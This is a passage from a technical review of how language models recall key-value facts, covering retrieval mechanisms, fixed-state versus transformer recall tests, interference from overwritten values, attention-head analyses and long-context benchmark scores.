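| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The name Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to pie | Pie |
| No effect | Nothing that changes the answer | Tea |

Some questions need the reflexive mechanism. To answer "Who loves tea?", a model has to find Tim, but the position of Tim can't contain the label "tea" because "tea" comes later. Instead, the position of "tea" can hold a pointer back to Tim.

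Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups. The positional mechanism worked well at both ends of a list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, many of the other answers came from nearby positions, and the models relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Position alone may be enough for very short lists. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that, with two facts, reversing their order reversed the direction in which a question shifted a model's internal state.

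The researchers combined all three mechanisms in one formula, which gives each candidate answer a score:

score of item i = positional term, a bell curve centred on one place + lexical term, if i is the match for the key + reflexive term, if i is the target of the pointer

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. Predicting from a single exact place, which earlier work had taken to be the whole mechanism, scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability. The 0.95 compares average probabilities on prompts with a copied state, where the mechanisms pointed to different answers, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of a model's ordinary errors.

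Ravulapalli and Chadha's curves don't separate the effect of the number of pairs from that of input length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the two by padding shorter lists with neutral sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 groups. The balance between the mechanisms still depended mainly on the number of groups. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened.

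The two studies agree that a pair's position in the list affects recall, but they disagree on how. If the positional mechanism is imprecise, a model should often return a neighbour's value, but Ravulapalli and Chadha found that neighbours' actions came up no more often than chance. They also found that recall did not recover towards the end of the list, possibly because they put 256 filler tokens between the list and the query, so even the last pair was far from the query. They also tested position without the lexical mechanism, which should matter here because each action follows its noun.

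How much a model relies on position also depends on its design. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 22 models. Thirteen of them use rotary position encoding, a standard way of marking where each token is, in the same way in every layer. In all 13, the positional mechanism was the most common of the three. In the other nine, which vary the encoding between layers or omit it from some, the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common. Among small models trained with the same settings, removing the encoding from the layers that can attend to the whole input roughly halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval. The models without it in those layers were better at finding several relevant items in long inputs but worse at telling similar keys apart. A result about which pairs fail in Pythia or Qwen2.5 may therefore not hold for newer designs.

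### From one query to many

Ravulapalli and Chadha ask one question per trial, but a program or a set of instructions may require a model to get many pairs right. If each of m queries has accuracy p, then

max(0, 1 − m(1 − p)) ≤ chance of getting all m right ≤ p

The chance that a model gets everything right is highest when its errors always occur together, so that each attempt is either entirely right or entirely wrong. It is lowest when each error falls in a different attempt.

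| Accuracy per query | Queries | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 32 | 68% | 72% | 99% |
| 90% | 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

If a model answers each query correctly 90% of the time, we still know almost nothing about how often it answers ten queries all correctly. An average over pairs can mislead even more when some places in the list are harder than others. For example, a model that always recalls nine pairs and never the tenth averages 90% but never recalls all ten. The chance of recalling every pair can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest pair.

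Errors on different parts of a task are often not independent. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test in which teams of models work out which wires to cut, teams succeeded 79% of the time when they had to make one cut. If cuts were independent, teams would make five correctly 31% of the time, but they did so 52% of the time, probably because a team that had made one cut correctly could use the same method for the rest. Recall errors could also occur together, for example if a long block of filler disrupts recall of the whole list.

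If a user doesn't know how a model's errors are related, they can be sure of a 95% chance of getting all ten pairs right only if the model's accuracy is at least 99.5% on each. *One ruler to measure them all* (2025) instead measures complete success directly in one of its needle-in-a-haystack tests, which includes several questions in one prompt and counts a response as correct only if every answer is right. Unlike single queries, such a test also includes the effect of having the model's earlier answers, including wrong ones, in its input when it answers later questions.

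## A five-fact test of models with up to 8 billion parameters

Ravulapalli and Chadha's models differed in training data, tokenizer and design, so it was hard to tell which of these limited recall. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2025) removed most of these differences by training 64 models from scratch on the same text, then asked each for one of five stated facts. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text in the input, the largest transformers answered correctly more than 97% of the time, while no fixed-state model exceeded 74%, even though five facts should take up almost none of such a model's memory.

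### The models and the question

The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Most were trained on 1 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, and four of the smallest were trained on 2 trillion. Sixteen were Llama-style transformers. The other 48 used three fixed-state designs: Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, and gated linear attention, which adds each new pair to a fading memory without correcting what is already there. All three designs had the same state size and divided their parameters the same way. One training run at 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000.

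Half of the models also had Canon layers. A Canon layer takes a weighted sum of the lists of numbers for a token and the three tokens before it, then adds the result to that token's list. The same kind of short convolution links keys to values in small recall models, but Canon layers apply it at several points in every block. They add less than 0.2% to the parameter count. The fixed-state models without Canon layers still had one ordinary short convolution per block.

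Each recall prompt gives the birth years of five people with random names, one sentence each. The years are all different and lie between 1950 and 2009. Wikipedia text separates the sentences, and the prompt ends with an unfinished sentence about the first person. The model gets credit if the right year appears in its next ten tokens. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time. Each score comes from 1,000 prompts and is the best result across two or three learning rates.

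The question is always about the first person, so the model has to recall the oldest of the five facts. The test is therefore harder for a model whose memory fades, and it does not measure how well the models would recall the other four facts.

### Where the models fail

Without any Wikipedia text, every design scored at least 99.1% at every size. The models therefore understood the question and could tell the five people apart. These are the scores for the largest models as the unrelated text grows:

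| Unrelated tokens | Transformers, 8 billion parameters | Fixed-state models, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | At most 50.2% |

Smaller fixed-state models did worse at 500 tokens, where the lowest score was 72.5%, from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. At all three sizes, even the weaker transformer beat the best fixed-state model at every one of these lengths except zero.

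The length of the training texts doesn't explain the gap, because the transformers were trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens and the fixed-state models with 1.3 billion parameters on inputs of 16,384. The best fixed-state score at 2,000 tokens, 73.3%, came from one of the smaller models. The largest fixed-state models were trained on inputs of only 4,096 tokens, which may have offset some of the benefit of their size.

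The transformers also lost accuracy at and beyond the end of their training range. With 4,000 unrelated tokens, the five sentences and the question can push the prompt past 4,096 tokens. At that length, the transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.8% without Canon layers and 93.1% with them. At 5,000 tokens, the transformers without Canon layers scored between 0% and 2.6%. Guessing a year from the list would score 20%, so they had mostly stopped answering with one. Those with Canon layers scored between 26.7% and 70.2%. The fixed-state models declined more gradually, and the best of them beat the transformers without Canon layers at 5,000 and 6,000 tokens.

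Dilution of attention is unlikely to explain such a sudden collapse. Going from 4,000 to 5,000 tokens adds only 25% more competing tokens, and an attention score about 0.2 higher for the right token could offset that. Position encoding is a more likely cause. The transformers with Canon layers also used rotary position encoding on only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, so their better scores may come partly from that change.

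### Why five facts can't fill the memory

Storing five years, each one of 60 possible years, takes about 30 bits. The largest fixed-state models have 32 layers, each with a state of just over a million numbers.

The model isn't told in advance which facts the question will be about, and the Wikipedia text contains other names and dates, so it may need to store far more than five facts. Even if it stored all 4,000 tokens, a single layer of this size would probably have room, since it could hold about 29,000 items by Lindqvist and Orvieto's estimate of one item per 36 numbers. They measured that rule in other fixed-state designs, but the estimated capacity would have to be seven times too high before 4,000 tokens filled even one layer.

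Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Part 4.1, makes a similar calculation for much smaller models. A Mamba-2 with 1.2 million numbers in its state struggled with up to 75 pairs, which take fewer than 1,700 bits. That is about 0.0014 bits per number, while Lindqvist and Orvieto's layers, trained only on recall, reached about 0.38. A single-layer Mamba-2 also did well when it had to learn only direct lookups.

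So the models had room for the facts but hadn't learned to use it reliably. Accuracy alone can't show whether they failed to store the year or failed to read it back. Allen-Zhu describes the problem as slow learning, and doesn't rule out that 10 trillion training tokens or a better mix of text would fix it. The DeltaNet model supports this view, because it could barely copy a passage until Lindqvist and Orvieto trained it to do so.

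### Why needle tests look perfect

The same models did almost perfectly on needle-in-a-haystack tests. With 500 tokens of other text, all of them scored at least 99.4%. With 8,000 tokens, the largest Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models scored 100% on one version, although they had trained on inputs half as long. These models can keep a fact for thousands of tokens, so fading can't be the only reason they failed with birth years.

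The needle in these tests is a sentence that gives a "special magic number" for some word. Allen-Zhu argues that the oddness of such a sentence is a cue for what to keep. A birth year in a Wikipedia passage lacks this cue because it looks like the text around it. The cue matters most for a fixed-state model, which has to select what to write into its memory before it reads the question.

The tests also differ in the number of similar facts. A single-needle test hides one fact, while this test hides five birth years, and the Wikipedia text may contain more. Having five similar facts isn't enough to cause failures, since the models were nearly perfect without the Wikipedia text, but it could make a weak memory trace easier to confuse with another. Hiding only one birth year in the same text would help separate the two explanations. Allen-Zhu also tried cities, college names, full birth dates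 and other wordings, and the fixed-state models remained unreliable with all of them.

The weakness was also hard to see on standard benchmarks. Averaged over 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, the largest Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers scored 68.2 and the best transformer of that size scored 67.7. These tests mostly measure what a model stored in its weights during training. On a set of tests that require reading a passage, the best transformer led the best fixed-state model by about 3 points at every size, a much smaller gap than in the birth-year test.

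### Predictions from models under 100 million parameters

Part 4.1 had already ranked these designs using synthetic tasks and models with fewer than 100 million parameters. It excluded ordinary associative recall as too shallow to compare designs. For example, a two-layer transformer 16 numbers wide could copy 500 tokens perfectly.

One of its replacements tests whether a model can follow a chain. The input lists links such as A to B and B to C in random order, and the model must name the item a given number of steps from A without writing down the steps in between. One step is ordinary associative recall. With more steps, errors add up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, would complete four steps 81% of the time and eight steps 66%. In one version of the task, fixed-state models struggled to reach 99% accuracy on even one or two steps, while transformers with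 Canon layers quickly became nearly perfect.

The large runs then tested several of the rankings from these small models. The middle column shows an intermediate experiment from Part 4.1, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

| Finding in the small models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
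| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Yes, in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, less rotary encoding helps on longer inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Among fixed-state models, Canon layers help gated linear attention most and Mamba-2 least | Not visible | Yes |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba-2 | Differences within noise | Yes |
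| Fixed-state models retrieve less reliably than transformers | Yes, but less clearly | Yes |
| Fixed-state models learn chains of several steps more slowly | All models failed | Nearly all models were close to chance |

The small synthetic tasks were better for ranking designs than the intermediate experiment, which took far more compute. In that experiment, changing only the random seed could change the score on FDA, the test of extracting facts from documents, by up to 9 points. Most differences between designs were smaller than that.

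The last row remains unconfirmed because chains were too hard for the large models. The chain test stated three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Every design scored within 5 points of that except the largest transformers, which scored about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were added. A transformer keeps every token, so limited memory can't explain this failure. With scores this close to guessing, the test can't rank the designs, just as a needle test can't when every model scores 100%.

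Results from the small models predicted how the designs would rank. They did not predict how accurate a fixed-state model would be after 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia, or that Canon layers would let the largest transformer reach the same score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, with about 30% fewer training tokens. The near-chance scores on two-step questions were also a surprise, because Allen-Zhu had expected 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens to be more than enough.

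This is good evidence that small experiments can rank large models, but it comes from one researcher, who also designed the tasks and Canon layers and chose which predictions to list. The match between gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet is the least convincing as a prediction, because Allen-Zhu added Gated DeltaNet to the small experiments in a later version of the paper, and the current version already cites results from the large models.

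### When a small test credits the wrong part

The comparison with Gated DeltaNet also raises doubts about what the delta rule contributes in language models. Gated DeltaNet led gated linear attention on the standard benchmarks at every size, by up to 1.1 points, when neither had Canon layers, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other when both had them. Their training losses also then rose and fell almost together. Allen-Zhu suggests that much of the delta rule's advantage on these benchmarks came from making nearby tokens easier to use, which a convolution does more directly. A convolution also made a large difference to the small delta-rule model in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*. A ranking of memory rules may therefore reflect the convolutions more than the rules if only some of the models have good convolutions.

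Improving recall can also make a model worse at other tasks. Allen-Zhu tested Trockman and colleagues' starting weights for Mamba, which improve recall, on the tasks in Part 4.1. The weights brought no measurable benefit and often lowered the scores.

### What Tasklets can and can't rank

*Tasklets* compares designs with even less compute. Zuhri and colleagues trained 24 designs on 16 tasks at three learning rates, in 1,152 runs of about seven minutes each on a single consumer graphics card. The tasks cover seven abilities, including recall, copying, counting and keeping track of a changing state.

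Softmax attention did best at recall, with some delta-rule models close behind. Most fixed-state models without the delta rule did poorly, as did older recurrent networks such as the LSTM. On state tracking, where a model has to keep a running sum or follow a series of rearrangements, the older networks did much better than softmax attention and the newer fixed-state models, which scored near zero. The number of tasks a design solves therefore depends heavily on which tasks are tested.

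Zuhri and colleagues trained no language models, so they can't show whether a better score in *Tasklets* leads to better language modelling. They present the benchmark as a check to run before a larger experiment. Their recall result favours softmax attention, as the birth-year test does, but the cause may be different because storage is tight in *Tasklets* and plentiful in the large models. The recall input in *Tasklets* has room for 64 pairs, and most of the designs with a matrix memory have 1,024 or 2,048 numbers per layer, which is enough for roughly 32 or 64 pairs by Lindqvist and Orvieto's rule for a larger vocabulary.

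Tuning may also have affected the results. Every run used the same seed, and the three learning rates were spaced a factor of ten apart. Okpekpe and Orvieto's results suggest that such a coarse search over learning rates could underestimate Mamba's performance.

### Needle scores and real tasks

A separate question is whether a synthetic test predicts how the same large model will do on real tasks. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on tasks such as answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising books and citing sources. For 35 of the models, it compared the ranking on each synthetic test with the rankings on real tasks, using inputs of 131,072 tokens. It measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

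No synthetic test had an average correlation above 0.8 with the real tasks, and the original needle test did not correlate above 0.8 with any single one. For example, at the full length, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 100% on the needle test and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36%, but Gemini scored 60 to Llama's 14 at sorting passages by relevance and 44 to Llama's 3 at answering with correct citations.

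Part of the problem is that most models scored close to either 100% or zero on the needle test. If 20 of 35 models tie at 100%, the test can't order 190 of the 595 possible pairs of models. Adding similar but wrong needles spread the scores out and made the ranking agree better with real tasks. Questions over retrieved passages worked even better, probably because all the passages are relevant enough to be distracting. The birth-year test has the same advantage over a single needle, since its facts resemble one another and the text around them.

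Yen and colleagues still recommend harder recall tests as a quick check during development. A model that can't find a stated fact is unlikely to do well on tasks that depend on finding one. But they found that model rankings often differed from one real task to another, so no recall test could match all of them.

Even the same kind of test may rank models differently at another input length. According to Allen-Zhu, *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared 26 transformer variants with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that their scores on short inputs didn't predict their performance after their developers extended them to handle longer inputs.

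## Overwritten values in large models

Addresses, prices and project deadlines change, so a model often has to recall the latest of several values for the same key. Schlag and colleagues tested this in 2021 on small linear-attention memories, and the purely additive one failed because it couldn't replace old entries. A softmax transformer also keeps the old entries. Old and new entries have the same key, so the model can't identify the current value by matching the key alone.

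Experimenters can make this task harder by adding updates without adding keys. The model still has to retrieve only one value per key, so the load stays the same, but each key has more outdated values that can interfere.

### Forty-six keys with up to 400 values each

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested more than 30 models, from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with over 600 billion, as well as closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt named 46 keys and then gave a stream of updates in random order. For example, the key "visual art" might have the value Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat and finally seascape. Every key received the same number of values, from 3 to 400, and the model had to report the latest value of each key. At the highest setting, the prompt contained 18,400 key-value pairs, and all but 46 were out of date.

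Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect scores. At 400 updates, the large models still did fairly well, while all but one of the medium-sized models scored 0%.

With few updates, a wrong answer was usually the value just before the latest one. As the number of updates grew, models returned much older values, and at the most difficult settings they often gave words that had never appeared in the prompt. Psychologists call the effect of old memories on newer ones proactive interference, and Wang and Sun adapted their test from experiments on this effect in people.

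The order of the updates also mattered. When all the updates to one key came before any updates to the next, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, then dropped abruptly to near zero. This threshold differed between models and was higher for larger models of the same family.

### Separating updates from length

More updates also make the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun fixed the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% with two keys and less than 5% with 46. Prompt length and the number of old values per key were both constant, so neither alone can explain the drop. The experiment mainly shows that reporting 46 keys in one reply is much harder than reporting two.

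Wang and Sun also made the values longer by joining several words into one string. With ten words per value, every model scored below 40%. Wang and Sun argue that updates, keys and longer values all use up a single limited resource. But the drop could be this steep without such a resource, because the model had to reproduce the whole string exactly. If errors were independent, a model that got each word right 91% of the time would get all ten right only 39% of the time.

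To compare models, Wang and Sun measured the area under each model's accuracy curve. In a regression on 30 models, a model's size class predicted this score (p = 0.005), but its context window, the longest input it accepts, did not (p = 0.886). Together, the two explained only 26% of the variation in scores. Some of the sizes are probably guesses, because Wang and Sun say they used only open models but list just 20 open non-reasoning models, fewer than the 30 in the regression.

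Among models with context windows of about 128,000 tokens, the reported squared rank correlation between size and score is 0.673. The reported p-value of 0.0016 suggests that 0.673 is the correlation itself, which would make its square about 0.45. In that case, size still matters, but less than the published figure implies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, did no better than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters.

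Telling a model to forget a key's earlier values helped little. Accuracy with 100 updates rose by less than 10 points, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange in the middle of the stream worked much better. The exchange consisted of a question, an invented answer and the start of a new task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45.

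Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, used a better control for length. They assigned one variable several values among unrelated lines, then compared the results with those from prompts of the same length that never reassigned it. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without reassignment, so length alone did almost no harm. With two old values, it scored 91% on 20-line prompts and 70% on 80-line prompts, and with eight, it scored 51% and 38% respectively. Old values therefore reduced accuracy more in longer prompts.

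Of Qwen's 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. The most recent old value was the most common wrong answer. When there were eight old values, it accounted for 44% of these errors, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choice.

Larger models handled more updates. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors in 50 prompts. In a separate set of 36 long dialogues with 256 old values each, it returned an old value 32 times, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at greater length, got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34.

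Those results count against two of Wang and Sun's conclusions. They had found that reasoning didn't help in three of four pairs of models, and they suggested that weak resistance to interference is inherent in transformers. Their tests ended in May 2025, before GPT-5 came out. However, Guo and colleagues asked models for the value of one key at a time, which is an easier task than reporting the values of 46 keys.

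### Wording and answer format

Some apparent failures come from unclear prompts. Guo and colleagues also wrote dialogues in which a user changes a preference and later mentions the old one again. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 74 of 600 correctly when the later mention could be read as another change of mind. When the user said that the old choice was no longer current, the model answered 375 correctly but still gave the outdated value in about a quarter of the dialogues. Ambiguity therefore explains many of the errors, but not all.

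The answer format can also hide the type of error. On another set of changing preferences, Qwen scored about 70% both when it wrote its own answers and when it chose from a list, but old preferences made up 82% of its errors when writing them and 29% when choosing. Having the model write its answers is therefore a better way to collect examples of this failure.

### Why the latest value can lose

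Guo and colleagues explain the failure with a one-layer transformer that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current value's attention score exceeds that of each of k old values by a margin m, the model outputs the current value with probability 1 / (1 + k·e^(−m)), as with dilution in ordinary recall. But the margin is harder to achieve here because the old values also have the right key, so only information about order can distinguish them from the current one.

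With a margin of 3, the model would be right 83% of the time with 4 old values, 56% with 16, 24% with 64 and 7% with 256. The formula's predicted accuracy, plotted against the logarithm of k, the number of old values, is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle. It resembles the decline Wang and Sun measured, although other mechanisms could produce a similar one.

Rotary position encoding makes a key's score rise and fall with distance, as a sum of waves, so it doesn't guarantee a preference for recent values. Guo and colleagues give an example with one wave that repeats every 10 tokens. A current value one token back scores 0.81 and an old value five tokens back scores −1, which makes the current value about six times as likely. If both move back by five tokens, they score −0.81 and 1, and the old value becomes about six times as likely. Real attention heads combine many waves,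 and a model can learn order in other ways, so the example shows only that the encoding can't be relied on to favor recent values by itself.

### Tracing the error in Pythia-160M

Guo and colleagues used Pythia-160M to find out which parts of a real model cause the error, because it fails often and its 144 attention heads are few enough to test one by one. In one of their conversation tests, it gave the old value in 129 of 144 trials (90%), while four models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters did so in less than 6%.

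In the main analysis, Pythia-160M received 648 prompts with four overwrites each. It answered 466 correctly, gave an old value for 142 and gave something else for 40. Matching failed prompts with similar ones that the model got right produced 96 usable pairs. The attention heads were ranked on 43 of these pairs, and the ranking was tested on the other 53.

The researchers ran a failed prompt while replacing the output of chosen heads with their output from the successful prompt, and measured how far this moved the score of the current value relative to the old one. Replacing 12 heads produced 0.81 of the change from replacing all 144, and adding more heads from the ranking raised this only to about 0.86. Head 10 in layer 8 alone produced 0.36 of the change from replacing all 144, and head 2 in the same layer produced 0.19. These fractions don't measure the share of errors corrected.

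A head can go wrong by attending to the wrong position or by passing on the wrong information from the right one. The researchers measured both:

| Average over 48 examples | Head 10, right answers | Head 10, old-value errors | Head 2, right answers | Head 2, old-value errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value's lead in the query-key match | 1.70 | −0.26 | 1.86 | −6.31 |
| Attention weight on the current value | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
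| Current value's lead in what the head transmits | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

When the model made errors, the match in both heads shifted away from the current value, but the information they would pass on from it hardly changed. In head 10, several old values could together outweigh the current value. The strongest old value received only about 1.3 times as much attention as the current one, but all four old values together received 60% of the attention.

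Removing heads tests whether they cause wrong answers or only accompany them. Guo and colleagues removed the heads that most promoted old values, which corrected 38.4% of 73 errors that they hadn't used to choose the heads. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, but some sets corrected nearly 30%. The targeted removal therefore did only modestly better than the best random ones, and it left most errors uncorrected.

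The researchers also traced the bad match in head 2 to its keys. Replacing what 12 components in layers 3 to 7 contributed to those keys closed 75% of the gap in answer scores between failed and successful prompts, compared with 6% for random replacements.

So a good part of the failure comes from how a few late heads match queries to keys, and from what earlier layers write into those keys. It is unclear how the model represents the order of the assignments, or whether those earlier components represent order at all. The experiments also don't explain why the model failed on 142 prompts and succeeded on 466 others with the same number of overwrites. There is also an asymmetry, in that removing the heads that favoured the current value turned only 4% of right answers into old values, about the same as removing random heads. The model may have several ways of finding the current value, so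 that losing one does little harm.

A repair in one place also becomes much less effective once the conversation continues. In the conversation test, the researchers replaced the latest assignment's key with one from a successful run. This fixed 93% of the errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation came first. The rest of the conversation mentioned the old value again, so the drop may be due to that mention, to distance, or to both.

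### Do larger models fail in the same way?

Results from Qwen2.5-7B support the same conclusion. Replacing the keys of old assignments closed 49% of the gap in answer scores, while replacing the key of the current assignment widened it. When the model gave an old value, it still stored the current one but failed to retrieve it. In these cases, a linear probe of its final layer assigned the current value an average probability of 85%, compared with 3% to 6% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

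The probe gave almost the same result for Llama-3.1-8B, at 82%. But average attention to old values was clearly higher on errors than on right answers only in Qwen, where the difference was 19.4 percentage points. In Llama it was 1.2 points, which could be chance.

Redirecting attention still raised Llama's accuracy, from 42% to 89%, without making any correct answer wrong. Guo and colleagues did this by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones in selected heads, by an amount adjusted to each prompt. Restating the current value just before the question raised accuracy only to 65%. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, a fixed adjustment corrected just 13 of the 491 errors in which the model answered with an old value. The method also needs a program that has already identified the current value, so it's more useful for studying the failure than for fixing it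 in practice.

### Multi-item retrieval in the leading models

The companies that make the largest models usually report a related test, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes it as a long artificial conversation in which the same request occurs several times and the model has to retrieve one particular instance. The other instances interfere with retrieval as old values do, but the right one isn't necessarily the latest.

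The test varies the number of instances, or needles, separately from the input length. One version has two needles, but the companies' recent reports use eight and vary only the length. OpenAI gives scores for ranges of length, such as 512,000 to 1 million tokens. Google instead gives one cumulative score for inputs up to 128,000 tokens, to allow comparison with earlier results, and another for inputs of exactly 1 million, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025).

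The newest of these figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the scores for the model of that name. The remaining figures come from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 comparison of several companies' models, and AnotherWrapper's public leaderboard, *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)*.

| Model | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs |
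|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (average up to 128,000 tokens) | 26.3% (1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | Not given | 36.6% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | 76% (1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000) | 73.8% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% (256,000 to 512,000) | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000 to 512,000) | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million) |

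OpenAI's best score on the longest inputs rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months. OpenAI left the Claude and Gemini columns empty for this test, so the table doesn't show how the newest models from different companies compare.

Both lengths used eight needles, so the number of needles can't have caused Gemini's decline. Guo and colleagues similarly found, on a much smaller scale, that the same number of old values did more harm in longer prompts. Longer MRCR conversations probably also contain more text that resembles the needles, which would add interference.

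Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs. That seems right for finding one of eight similar items. But Wang and Sun's test has 400 values per key, and near-perfect MRCR scores can't show how well a model would do with hundreds of similar items.

Tests that require several dependent lookups are still harder. GraphWalks gives a model a long list of links in a network. According to Agentpedia, which summarised Anthropic's results from June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at 1 million tokens on finding the items that link directly to a given item. On searching outwards through the network, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million.

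Guo and colleagues found a much larger drop with logs of 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 91.5% on MRCR with up to 512,000 tokens, correctly named the current contents of a slot in only 9 of 40 logs. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 right, and nine of its other answers hit the output limit. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt stated the final contents directly. Each move depends on the result of earlier ones, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per operation would get through a whole log without a mistake only 13% of the time. The low scores may therefore come more from errors in working out the current state than from confusing it with old values.
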